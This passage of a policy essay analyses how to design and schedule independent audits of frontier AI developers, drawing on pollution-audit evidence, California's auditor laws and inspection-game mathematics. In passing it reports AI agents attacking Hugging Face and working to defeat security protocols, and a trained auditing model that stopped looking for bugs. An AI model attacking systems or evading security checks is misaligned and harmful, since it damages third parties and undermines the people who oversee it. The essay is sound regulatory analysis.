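Under the old rules, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, while true emissions were usually higher. For particulates, the dust and soot in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit when the true figure was 59%. Every plant was audited on schedule, but even if all the reported violations were real, the audits caught only about one violating plant in eight, which makes d roughly 0.12.

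Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread among plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, who were also the most likely to be punished. Honest reports seem to have reduced pollution because a regulator was ready to act on them.

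An AI regulator can borrow only part of this. The researchers made their changes as a package, so nobody can separate the effect of random assignment from that of back-checks. A regulator that copied only the central payment might get much less improvement. Particulates are also easy to back-check, because a second technician can measure the same chimney and compare the two numbers. A regulator could check an AI auditor's factual findings in the same way, by repeating a sample of model tests or asking for the log that shows when a test ran. It would be harder to back-check a judgement that a safeguard is good enough, because two honest auditors may disagree.

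Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to assign them at random. Frontier AI has perhaps a dozen developers and very few firms able to audit them, so a random draw might include only two or three firms. Those not chosen would often be selling the same developer other services, such as evaluations, and would still want to please it.

AI auditors need more than fees from their clients. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 of free API credits, which pay for use of its models, according to an article reproduced in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A central pool could have paid for the credits, but METR would still have needed OpenAI to supply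 the model.

Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pool the money for evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Pooling would at least change who pays the auditor, which is the simplest part of the problem. But if the developer still chose the auditor, the auditor would have nearly as much reason to please the developer as before.

### Paying for catches or docking pay for misses

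Once someone other than the developer pays the auditor, that payer has to decide what to reward. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue in *Both Eyes Open* that paying for each violation caught would backfire.

In their model of a "regulatory market", the government sets safety targets and licenses private overseers, and every AI company must use one. Each overseer first decides whether to invest in good methods. Investing adds a cost but gives the overseer some chance of catching an unsafe company. An overseer that doesn't invest catches nobody. The companies see whether their overseer has invested and then decide how to behave. Some always develop safely, some never do, and some do so only when the overseer has invested.

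A company that skips safety moves faster and usually wins the race to market, but it risks a disaster. If the overseer catches the company, it must slow to below the safe speed and will probably lose the race. A good overseer matters most over a middle range of risks, which Bova and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where society would be better off if everyone were careful but each company gains by cutting corners.

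The model compares two ways to pay the overseer. A "bounty" pays only when the overseer catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive pays unless the government finds that the overseer missed unsafe conduct it should have caught. The table shows the overseer's average earnings after costs in an example where the payment is 2, good methods cost 1 and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, and the government learns of every miss.

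| How the company behaves | Bounty, good methods | Bounty, no effort | Vigilant, good methods | Vigilant, no effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful only if the overseer is good | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The top row shows why bounties fail. An overseer with good methods deters the company from cutting corners, so the overseer finds no violations and earns no bounty. Because it loses money on those methods, it stops investing in them, and the company notices and goes back to cutting corners. Under the vigilant scheme, the overseer is paid when the company behaves, so deterrence becomes profitable.

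The bottom row shows a weakness in the vigilant scheme. If companies behave well whatever happens, an overseer earns most by doing nothing, because there are no missed violations for the government to discover. The overseer's skills then decay, and it couldn't tell if a company later started behaving badly.

The vigilant scheme also depends on the government finding out what auditors missed. If it can't, the scheme turns into a flat fee, which Bova and colleagues point out gives nobody a reason to invest. They accept that the government would need a strong monitoring capacity of its own. In Gujarat, the back-checks provided that monitoring. For AI, the government would have to learn of misses from repeat audits, incident reports or whistleblowers, and for a rare catastrophe it might find out too late for anyone to learn from the miss. A regulator could still get some of the benefit by holding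 back part of each auditor's fee for two or three years and paying it only if later checks found nothing the auditor had missed.

The model is better at showing the direction of incentives than their strength. It simulates 50 overseers and 50 AI companies that gradually copy the most successful strategies, and the real market is too small and young for that kind of learning. It also predicts a drawback that advocates of auditing tend to omit, which is that good overseers slow companies down for little benefit when the risk is low and the gains from moving fast are large. Bova and colleagues therefore advise against paying overseers too generously unless the harm to outsiders could be very large, as it could be with catastrophic risk.

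### California regulates the auditors first

California Governor Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026, that set rules for AI auditors but do not require anyone to hire one.

From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether a developer follows its own framework, as SB 53 requires it to, would seem to count, but a study of a model's abilities that a developer commissions for its own information probably would not.

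A registered auditor may accept reasonable pay but may not have any other interest in the client likely to impair its independence. It may not audit systems that it designed or ran. Nobody who had a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months may work on the audit, and nobody working on it may negotiate for a job at the client until it ends. An earlier draft also barred auditors from working for the client for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature dropped this. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period both before and after an audit. The one after seems important because an auditor's most likely next employer is a company they have just audited.

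The state agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not silence or punish employees who report misconduct. These rules make it more likely that someone will expose a dishonest auditor, and they make the consequences for the auditor more serious. The client can still choose the auditor and drop it. The auditor must give the client a report whose contents include a description of any material gaps in its access, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish the report.

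SB 813 adds a voluntary tier for auditors with proven expertise, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). The state agency will designate them after considering their staff, methods and conflicts of interest. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which lets an IVO accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. A flat fee satisfies that rule even when both sides know that a harsh report would end the relationship. Each IVO must also report every year on its methods and on any funding changes that bear on its independence, and the agency must set up procedures for suspending an IVO that falls short.

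A developer might volunteer for an audit because it could help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law firm writing on Mondaq finds the exact meaning unclear, but thinks courts may count an audit in the company's favour. The first version of the bill offered developers much stronger protection. If a model had a certificate, courts would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to rebut that presumption (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

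Dropping the presumption was probably wise, because the presumption would have made a certificate from a lenient auditor very valuable. The weaker wording gives developers less reason to look for a lenient auditor, but also less reason to be audited at all. A plaintiff could presumably also use an audit to show that the company knew of a fault and did not fix it, so a developer with something to hide may decide that it is safer not to be audited.

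Nine days later Newsom signed an order to speed up the agency's work. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to build bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked to defeat security protocols. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), the agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, and complete the main work on the register by December 1, 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

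The order also asked a panel of experts to consider whether frontier developers should have to embed an IVO in their laboratories to conduct regular audits. An auditor on site would see more than one who reads documents once a year. It could read risk assessments in draft, and engineers could tell it about problems informally. But people who share an office with a safety team for two years tend to become friends with the team, which might make the auditor's reports less candid, particularly if the developer could ask for someone else. Rotating the auditor's staff and having the state choose the IVO would both help.

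The panel's recommendations, which Newsom released on November 18, go beyond both laws. The state would set baseline standards and require companies to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). It would also license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that was no longer independent or competent. CalMatters reports that the panel also wants California to consider having officials assign auditors to companies, which resembles the Gujarat design. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four panel members, co-wrote the 2019 proposal for regulatory markets on which Bova and colleagues based their model.

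Another recommendation would put a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors and spend the money on a public computing cluster. This would tax audits, which the state wants more of, and nudge companies towards cheaper ones. None of these recommendations is law, as Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, and the legislature does not return until December 7.

### What queries alone cannot reveal

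An honest auditor can still miss a violation if its access is too limited to reveal it. Suppose a developer's framework requires extra security for the weights of any model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The developer declares that its new model can't do this and skips the extra security. An auditor with an ordinary customer account asks the model 500 questions about growing a pathogen. The model refuses almost all of them and gives textbook answers to the rest, so the auditor finds nothing to contradict the developer.

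But a model may know the answers it refuses to give. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and often add separate filters. If the auditor could put the same questions to a version of the model without the refusal training and filters, it might get 380 useful answers. That would show that the model had the dangerous skill and that the developer was breaking its own rule. The refusals would give no protection once a thief had the weights. For this violation, d would be zero for an auditor that could only send queries, however honest, skilled or well paid it was.

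Testing the unprotected version of the model would show what it can do, but not whether the developer had made an honest mistake. To determine that, the auditor would need to see the company's own test results and staff messages about them, and to talk to the person who signed the declaration. If the company had run a similar test and obtained a similar result, the declaration would be a false statement about risk rather than an honest mistake about the model.

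### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels according to how much a reader must take on trust.

An AAL-1 audit covers a particular system over a limited time. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can say little about anything beyond that system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.

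AAL-2 covers the company as well as the system. The auditor sees more non-public material, relies less on the company's own statements, and examines how people make decisions about risk. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. An Illinois auditor, who has a right to materials but no express right to interviews, might not meet that standard.

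AAL-3 covers all relevant systems, processes and risks, and checks more of the company's assumptions. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and an auditor could rule out any material deception by the developer. Brundage and colleagues say that neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, so they don't recommend either today. To be sure that a developer had shown it every model, for example, an auditor would need to know what all the developer's computers had been doing, which is much harder than reading the records of the models it already knows about.

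The levels help regulators mainly by preventing companies from passing off a light audit as a deep one. An AAL-1 audit can find no problems even when there are serious ones elsewhere in the company. If a law requires "an audit" without stating the level, developers have an incentive to buy the cheapest.

To keep secrets from leaking, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents, or having an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share directly. The second idea needs care, because a developer that supplied the summariser would have some control over what the auditor learned.

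In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter about standards for evaluators, which Jefferson Public Radio describes. They asked developers to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as the company's own safety employees. This simpler benchmark would avoid much of the negotiation over which documents evaluators may see. It would also expose any developer that withheld information from its own safety staff.

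### Subjective judgements and scarce auditors

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature". According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett, who testified for the Chamber, said that AI auditing lacks objective standards and a professional framework for judging an auditor's quality. Bennett warned that a register without these would encourage inconsistent audits and breed distrust. A developer's reputation could then depend on which private firm audited it.

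Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who spoke for the bill, answered this kind of doubt by saying that businesses would not work without audited financial statements. The comparison helps the doubters because accountants work to agreed standards. It also helps Ellerveld, because accountants still have to make judgements, such as how many of a bank's loans will go bad, and few people conclude from this that banks should audit themselves.

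The Chamber's objection is weak against an audit of compliance and much stronger against an audit of adequacy, because a log can show whether a test ran before a release but not whether the test was good enough. A regulator could avoid the problem by asking only questions with factual answers. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists simply to meet a legal requirement, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes.

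Reducing the room for arbitrary judgement is better than banning judgement altogether. SB 813 requires working groups on standards that include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and the November recommendations would have the state set the baseline. Either would take some decisions away from the firm doing the audit. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their work so that others can judge its quality. A regulator could also occasionally give two firms the same evidence and see how much their conclusions differ.

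The shortage of auditors is harder to fix by law. Guidelines from O'Shaughnessy and colleagues call for expertise in areas ranging from privacy and mental health to cybersecurity and physical safety, and for assessors to examine the company's internal incentives. Few organisations have all the expertise this requires. Brundage and colleagues propose that firms subcontract or form consortia to fill the gaps, and that auditors automate routine checks. Narrowing the scope of audits would also help. The California panel confined itself to catastrophic risk, and its members argue that auditors who gain experience in that area will make it easier to evaluate models for other harms.

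Delaying mandatory audits until there are enough auditors may not produce them, since firms have little reason to train people for work that nobody has to buy. Setting a date for the requirement gives firms a reason. While good auditors are scarce, a state that assigns them can send them to the developers whose models pose the greatest risk, an advantage that supporters of state assignment rarely mention. If developers hire their own auditors, the best ones go to the developers that pay most or object least.

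AI auditing methods are immature, and nobody yet knows how often a competent auditor would miss a serious violation. With a developer's help, a regulator could plant known faults, such as a disabled filter, a backdated approval or a test result missing from the file, and count how many the auditors found. Even a rough count would give a better estimate of d than anyone has now.

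## Calculating how often to audit

A regulator that can estimate d can work out how often to audit. The usual tool is the inspection game, a small model from game theory in which one side must obey a rule and the other checks whether it does. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces these models to work on arms control in the 1960s and describes later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring. "Inspection" here covers any outside check, so the same arithmetic applies to a private auditor in Illinois and to officials from the EU's AI Office.

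### The basic game

The simplest version has one developer, one regulator and one year. The developer either complies with its obligations or violates them, and the regulator either audits or doesn't. Their choices depend on five quantities:

- b is what the developer gains from a violation. It keeps this gain even if an audit finds the violation.
- S is the total sanction, meaning everything the developer loses when an audit finds a violation, including fines, lost business and changes that the regulator orders.
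- d is the detection probability.
- c is what an audit costs the regulator.
- V is what finding a violation is worth to the regulator, for example because it can then prevent the harm.

Suppose a developer's framework requires two more weeks of testing before a release, and skipping the tests would bring in an extra $20 million (b). Suppose also that S is $100 million, d is 0.5, c is $2 million and V is $40 million. All five numbers are illustrative. The table shows the average result for each side in millions of dollars. It leaves out the harm from the violation itself, which doesn't affect whether an audit is worth its cost.

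| | Regulator audits | Regulator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer violates | Developer −30, regulator +18 | Developer +20, regulator 0 |
| Developer complies | Developer 0, regulator −2 | Developer 0, regulator 0 |

A developer that violates and faces an audit keeps its $20 million but has an even chance of losing $100 million, so on average it loses $30 million. The regulator spends $2 million on the audit and has an even chance of a discovery worth $40 million, so on average it gains $18 million.

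If the regulator always audits, the developer does better by complying. But auditing a compliant developer costs $2 million and finds no violation, so the regulator would rather stop. Once it stops, the developer does better by violating, and audits become worth doing again. So for any pair of fixed choices, one side would do better by changing its choice.

This problem arises when both sides decide at the same time, so neither knows the other's choice. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits that check whether an AI company has removed particular data from a trained model. It assumes simultaneous decisions because real audits are often unannounced and undisclosed.

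In the only stable outcome, each side acts unpredictably, at rates that leave the other with nothing to gain by changing. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves that a game with these circular preferences has exactly one such equilibrium. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) gives the equivalent result for inspections that can miss a violation.

The audit rate comes from the developer's side of the table. If the regulator audits with probability p, a violation brings in b and costs p × d × S on average. The two are equal at the deterring audit rate:

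p* = b / (dS) = 20 / (0.5 × 100) = 0.4

If the chance of an audit is above 40%, violating loses money on average, and below 40% it pays.

The violation rate comes from the regulator's side. If the developer violates with probability q, an audit costs c and returns q × d × V on average, so auditing just pays for itself at:

q* = c / (dV) = 2 / (0.5 × 40) = 0.1

A regulator that expects fewer than one developer in ten to violate would lose money by auditing. These rates can hold without either side choosing at random. With ten developers, the regulator might audit four each year while one breaks the rules. With a single developer, the rates describe how likely the developer thinks an audit is and how likely the regulator thinks a violation is.

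Real players may never settle at these rates. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trained two small language models in a version of this game. One wrote computer programs, and the other could either write a test to expose a bug or decline to. In one run with fixed rewards, the programs improved and bugs became less common, so the auditing model had too little to gain from looking for them. Partway through training it was declining 99.7% of the time, and the remaining bugs got through. A government that sets its audit budget according to last year's findings could likewise cut audits too far after a year with few violations.

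### When no audit rate is high enough

If the developer stood to lose only Illinois's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, the formula would give p* = 20 / (0.5 × 1) = 40, but an audit rate is a probability and can't be higher than 1. Even if an audit were certain, the developer would face an average fine of $500,000 against a gain of $20 million.

The fine alone therefore couldn't deter this violation. With a yearly audit and a detection probability of 0.5, S must be at least b/d, or $40 million, so lost customers and ordered changes would need to cost the developer at least $39 million on top of the fine. A developer with billions in revenue could easily lose that much if a few big customers left after reading the audit report.

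Weak audits cause the same problem. With S at $100 million, yearly audits deter the violation only if each has at least a 20% chance of finding it. An auditor that catches and reports 21% of violations, like the invented one in the previous section, would have to audit at a rate of 0.95. In Gujarat under the old rules, d was about 0.12, so p* would be 1.67.

### The paradox of penalties

If the legislature doubles S to $200 million, the deterring audit rate falls by half, to 0.2. But the violation rate, q*, stays at 0.1 because S doesn't appear in its formula.

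At first, developers still face a 40% chance of an audit and a much larger sanction, so they stop violating and audits find nothing. If the regulator audits only when the expected benefit covers the cost, it then cuts back until violating is worthwhile again. Violations rise to one in ten, the level at which auditing breaks even. The tougher penalty has saved the regulator money without reducing violations.

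The table shows how the two rates change when one number in the example changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Deterring audit rate p* | Violation rate q* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| S doubles to $200 million | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| b doubles to $40 million | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| V doubles to $80 million | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| c doubles to $4 million | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| d rises to 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

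Only d affects both rates. A better audit makes a violation riskier for the developer and makes auditing worthwhile for the regulator even when violations are rarer.

Better audits usually cost more. The regulator's average yearly spending per developer is p* × c, and both this spending and q* depend on c/d. Raising d from 0.5 to 0.8 is therefore an improvement only if the price of an audit rises by less than 60%, to below $3.2 million. If the better audit cost $4 million, the regulator would spend $1 million a year per developer instead of $800,000, and the violation rate would rise to 0.125.

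*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a related example about India's data protection rules, which require yearly independent audits of certain organisations. An auditor checks 8 of an organisation's 20 controls, and has an 80% chance of noticing a fault in any control it checks. The chance of catching a particular fault is therefore 40% × 80%, or 32%. The book concludes that the audit cycle matters less than the detection rate.

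That claim is too strong for the case of a developer deciding whether to violate. The expected sanction is p × d × S, so doubling the audit rate p deters as much as doubling the detection probability d. The book's argument about cost is better. Automated checks can raise d for almost nothing, while a second audit probably costs about as much as the first. The auditor can also raise d by choosing the 8 controls most likely to be faulty instead of picking them at random.

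### What people did in the laboratory

The paradox assumes that both sides calculate well and expect each other to do the same. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) credits the paradox to Tsebelis and tests it on 196 people in Leipzig. Participants earned money in a quiz. Half could then steal from one another, while the other half could pay to inspect.

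A thief gained 5 points from each theft, and the victim lost 10. Inspectors spent 5 points on each inspection, which always revealed a theft, and earned 10 points if there was one. The penalty for a caught thief was 6 points in half of the 30 rounds and 25 points in the other half. One group started with the low penalty and the other with the high one. The table compares the predictions with the interquartile range of the results across rounds.

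| | Predicted | Group that started with the low penalty | Group that started with the high penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts, low penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Thefts, high penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspections, low penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspections, high penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Inspectors did check less often when the penalty rose, as the theory predicts, but not nearly enough to cancel the penalty's effect. The higher penalty reduced theft in both groups. Rauhut and Junker attribute this to the limits of people's strategic reasoning, and a simulation in which about half of each decision was random matched their data well. That fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because random choices pull every rate towards 50%, and most of the observed rates were near 50%.

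*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) also reports that people learned only slowly in this game. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (2015), Rauhut tested the effect of raising V with 200 new participants. Larger rewards for inspectors reduced theft, as the formula for q* predicts, but also increased inspections, which the formula does not predict.

*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026), a newer experiment, put 675 people into groups of three. One member could take money meant for the German Red Cross, and another, the enforcer, chose how likely the group was to detect this, paying more for a higher chance. Instead of relaxing when penalties were higher, enforcers chose higher detection rates, but only when a participant had chosen the penalty and not when a computer had drawn it at random.

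These enforcers earned nothing from catching anyone, so their behaviour doesn't test the paradox directly. But it suggests what officials who care about the rule itself might do, and real regulators may be more like those officials than like the paid inspectors in Leipzig.

A regulator can't predict from these results exactly what would happen with AI developers. Companies have lawyers and economists who can calculate better than volunteers playing for a few euros. But the Leipzig participants had 30 rounds to learn, and yearly audits starting in 2028 would not reach a thirtieth round until 2057. Higher penalties would probably reduce violations somewhat. The regulator should also expect pressure to cut audits that keep finding nothing.

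### Announcing the rate in advance

The paradox disappears if the regulator announces its audit rate and keeps to it, which game theorists call inspector leadership. *Inspector Leadership*, a textbook chapter on verification, points out that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases. The equilibrium of the basic game fits that observation poorly because it always includes some violations.

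Suppose the regulator announces that each developer has a 41% chance of an audit this year. A violation now earns the developer $20 million but costs it an average of 0.41 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $20.5 million. A strategic developer, meaning one that complies only when complying pays, will comply every time. The developer no longer has to guess what the regulator will do, and the regulator won't audit less often when it finds no violations.

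Von Stengel proves that the best audit rate for the regulator to announce is the one it would use in the simultaneous game. At exactly 40%, the developer has no reason to prefer complying or violating, so the regulator can announce a slightly higher rate to make complying the better choice. Violations then stop, which benefits the regulator and leaves the developer no worse off, since its average payoff is zero in both versions.

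To see how much the regulator gains by announcing its audit rate, suppose each violation does $40 million of harm, all of which the regulator can prevent if it finds the violation in time. When the regulator and the developer choose at the same time, one developer in ten violates, which costs an average of $4 million per developer per year. The audits don't reduce this loss, because they cost as much as the harm they prevent. With an announced rate there are no violations, and the audits cost about $800,000 per developer.

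Higher penalties are now useful to the regulator. If S doubles, the regulator can announce an audit rate just above 0.2 and spend half as much on audits, and developers will still comply. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves a more general version for people who may lie to obtain a benefit. Once the regulator has committed itself, raising the penalty or cutting the cost of an audit can only help. But the proof assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the gain from lying, so it wouldn't cover a $1 million fine for a violation worth $20 million to the developer.

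The experiment by Friehe and colleagues gives another reason to publish the audit rate. Potential thieves knew the penalty but not the chance of detection, and the researchers paid them for guessing that chance correctly. On average, their guesses hardly changed with the penalty, even where enforcers chose higher detection rates for higher penalties. The EU has no inspection schedule, so developers there have to make the same kind of guess.

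### Making the promise believable

If an announced audit rate deters violations, every audit costs $2 million and finds nothing, so the regulator is tempted to save money by quietly skipping some. A developer that expects this won't believe the announcement. Von Stengel notes that an inspector that can't commit to inspecting would stop once the other side complied.

Researchers have also studied this worry in experiments. Cochard, Le Gallo and Franckx (2015), in *Regulation of Pollution in the Laboratory*, designed an experiment around commitment problems, because an environmental agency may have an incentive to announce high inspection probabilities. *Self-regulation and meta-regulation* deals with industry bodies that oversee their own members. Such a body may announce a stricter regime than it carries out, and end up leaving all the oversight to the government. Experiments supported this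 prediction. The suggested remedy is for the government to check that the body does what it announced, without taking over its work.

A regulator can also make the promise believable by choosing the developers in public. Von Stengel imagines a "roulette wheel" whose odds anyone can verify. With ten developers and an audit rate of 0.4, the regulator could draw four names each January, then publish the list and proof that the draw was fair once the audits were over.

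Drawing a fixed number of developers to audit each year is better than giving each developer a separate 40% chance, because it lets anyone check whether the regulator is keeping its promise. If the regulator has promised four audits a year, anyone can count them. Under separate chances, a developer would have about a 22% chance of going three years without an audit, so a developer that did couldn't tell whether the regulator was cheating.

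A legal duty to audit every year is the simplest promise of this kind. The Illinois law sets p at 1, and only the legislature can change it, so no official can lower it to save money. The developer pays the auditor, so the state has little to gain from a skipped audit. The developer must also publish each report, so outsiders would notice if one were missing.

In the example, yearly audits are two and a half times as frequent as necessary, which leaves a margin for error. With S at $100 million, yearly audits would still deter if d were as low as 0.2, or if b were as high as $50 million.

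But the law commits the state only to a number of audits, not their quality. A developer that can't avoid an audit can still hire a lenient auditor, as Gujarat's plants did under the old rules. S is also uncertain, because the Illinois attorney general decides whether to sue. To make the whole threat believable, a regulator would need to publish the minimum access an auditor must have and the share of audits it will repeat, then penalise the violations it finds.

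### Where the model fits AI developers badly

Inspection games suit a tax office better than an AI regulator. A tax office deals with so many people that a 10% violation rate may be tolerable, and no single taxpayer matters much. Das and colleagues make that assumption explicitly. If each of a dozen frontier developers had an independent 10% chance of violating in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 72%. Even with d at 0.8 and a violation rate of 6.25%, it would be 54%.

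The developers' choices also affect one another. If one company gets ahead by skipping tests, its rivals lose customers while they finish their own, so each has more to gain from skipping tests too. A regulator that tolerates one violation may soon face several. This makes the announced rate much more attractive than the simultaneous game, because the announced rate is meant to prevent every violation.

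The regulator also doesn't know b. A developer may have a rough idea of what a two-week delay would cost it, but it has good reason to keep the figure private, and the figure changes whenever a competitor releases a model. Staff conscience may offset part of the gain, by an amount no outsider can measure. Each extra $10 million of b adds 0.2 to the audit rate needed for deterrence, so an announced rate of 0.4 won't deter a developer whose b is $25 million.

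Auditing too often is a less expensive mistake than auditing too rarely. Doubling the announced rate from 0.4 to 0.8 costs an extra $800,000 per developer per year and deters developers whose gain is up to $40 million. If an undetected violation does $40 million of harm, the higher rate is worth its cost if there is at least a 2.5% chance that b is between $20 million and $40 million. A regulator that is unsure of b should therefore audit more often than its best guess implies, if there are enough competent auditors.

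No developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic, but the formula for p* doesn't include the size of the harm. To deter a developer, the expected sanction only has to exceed what the developer gains, which may be far less than the harm it risks. A $100 million sanction can stop a company from skipping a $20 million test even if the test guards against far greater harm.

Deterrence fails when the gain from a violation is very large. If a developer's managers believe that a few months' lead could decide who controls the most valuable technology in history, b might be in the billions, and no realistic combination of audits and sanctions would outweigh it. A regulator would then need the power to stop a release, not just punish the company afterwards. V also depends on when the regulator finds the violation, because finding it after a catastrophe is too late to prevent the harm.

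The game covers only violations that someone chooses. Anthropic's contractor platforms ran without bioweapon filters for almost a year because of a misapplied flag, and there is no sign that the company gained from it. A higher sanction might have made staff check more carefully, but nobody was weighing b against dS. Audits can still be worthwhile for catching accidental failures, even at a developer that the regulator trusts completely. If one developer in five had such a failure each year, an audit in the example would cost $2 million and return 0.2 × 0.5 × $40 million, or $4 million.

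Finally, the basic game assumes that everyone can agree on what counts as a violation. Many obligations in a frontier AI framework are matters of judgement, such as whether a safeguard was adequate, so an auditor may accuse a developer that did its best to comply. Von Stengel lists false alarms among the possible extensions of the model, and the simplest version is easy to work out. Let f be the probability that an audit wrongly reports a violation. A compliant developer then loses p × f × S on average, and the deterring rate becomes:

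p* = b / ((d − f)S)

If f is 0.1, p* rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If f is 0.3, p* rises to 1, because an audited developer has a 30% chance of punishment if it complies and a 50% chance if it violates, so complying reduces that risk by only two-fifths. A regulator that cut f from 0.3 to 0.1 by rewriting a vague rule could halve the number of audits it needs without improving the auditors' access.

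## Fixed dates, triggers and surprise visits

A regulator that knows how many audits it needs still has to decide when to hold them. For some violations, the audit's date hardly matters. If a developer skips two weeks of testing in March, the release checklist will still show the gap in December, so a yearly audit can find it as easily as a surprise visit in April. Backdated approvals and missing risk assessments also leave traces, as long as the developer must keep its documents and can't alter them undetected.

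Other violations leave nothing for an auditor to find a month later. For example, a developer might stop monitoring its internal AI agents for a day to speed up a project, or let engineers copy model weights to an unapproved machine and then delete the copy.

These violations are much harder to deter. In the previous section's example, a yearly audit with a 50% chance of finding a $20 million violation would deter it if the total sanction, S, was above $40 million. Now suppose the violation lasts one day and leaves no record, and the auditor spends four randomly chosen weeks of the year on site. The chance that the auditor is there on the right day is 4/52, or about 8%. If the auditor still has a 50% chance of finding the violation when on site, S would have to exceed $520 million.

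The cheapest remedy is often to ensure that violations leave a record. If a developer must log every change to its monitoring, in a form its own staff can't edit, a yearly audit can check the log. But this works only while the log is running. The flag that disabled the bioweapon filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms also disabled their logging. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American pollution monitors for strategic shutdowns and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of suspicious monitors. A regulator that relies on a developer's logs should treat any unexplained gap in them as a violation.

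### Few inspections, many periods

Where records are not enough, the regulator has to spread a few visits over a long time. Dresher analysed this problem in a 1962 RAND Corporation memorandum on arms control. In Dresher's game, an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods. The other side knows how many inspections remain and chooses one period in which to commit a violation. An inspection in that period always catches the violation, which ends the game.

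The smallest case has two half-years and one inspection. Suppose a developer gains 1 from an uncaught violation and loses 1 if the inspector catches it. The table shows the developer's result.

| | Developer violates in the first half | Developer waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits in the first half | −1 | 1 |
| Inspector holds the visit back | 1 | 0 |

A developer that waits gains 1 if the inspector has already used the visit, because nobody will be watching in the second half. If the inspector still has the visit, they will use it in the second half, so the developer complies and gets 0.

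Let x be the chance of a visit in the first half. A developer that violates at once earns −x + (1 − x), or 1 − 2x, on average, and one that waits earns x. When x is 1/3, the developer expects to gain 1/3 either way. Choosing the half by coin toss would be worse for the inspector, because a developer that waited would gain 1/2. The inspector should save the visit for the second half two times in three, because a visit that hasn't happened yet still deters.

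Von Stengel solves the game for any number of periods and inspections. Let n be the number of periods left, m the number of inspections left, and r the developer's loss if caught divided by its gain if not. The chance of an inspection in the next period should be:

p = K(n − 1, m − 1) / K(n, m)

where K(n, m) = C(n, 0)r^m + C(n, 1)r^(m−1) + … + C(n, m), and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n.

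In the $20 million example, a developer that is caught ends up $80 million worse off, so r is 4. With one audit in four quarters, K(4, 1) = 4 + 4 = 8 and K(3, 0) = 1, so the chance of an audit in the first quarter is 1/8. The chance is also 1/8 in each of the second and third quarters, and 5/8 in the last. If every audit is certain to find a current violation, the developer can still expect to gain $7.5 million. A second audit cuts this to about $1.6 million, and a third to about $130,000.

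In Dresher's model, the developer either violates once or tries to violate as often as possible. Von Stengel allows any number of violations, each with its own reward, and finds that the best inspection schedule doesn't depend on how many the developer plans or has already got away with. This is useful because a regulator rarely learns what happened in a period it didn't inspect. But the result holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to the gain from it. A fixed fine doesn't meet that condition, although lost customers might come closer.

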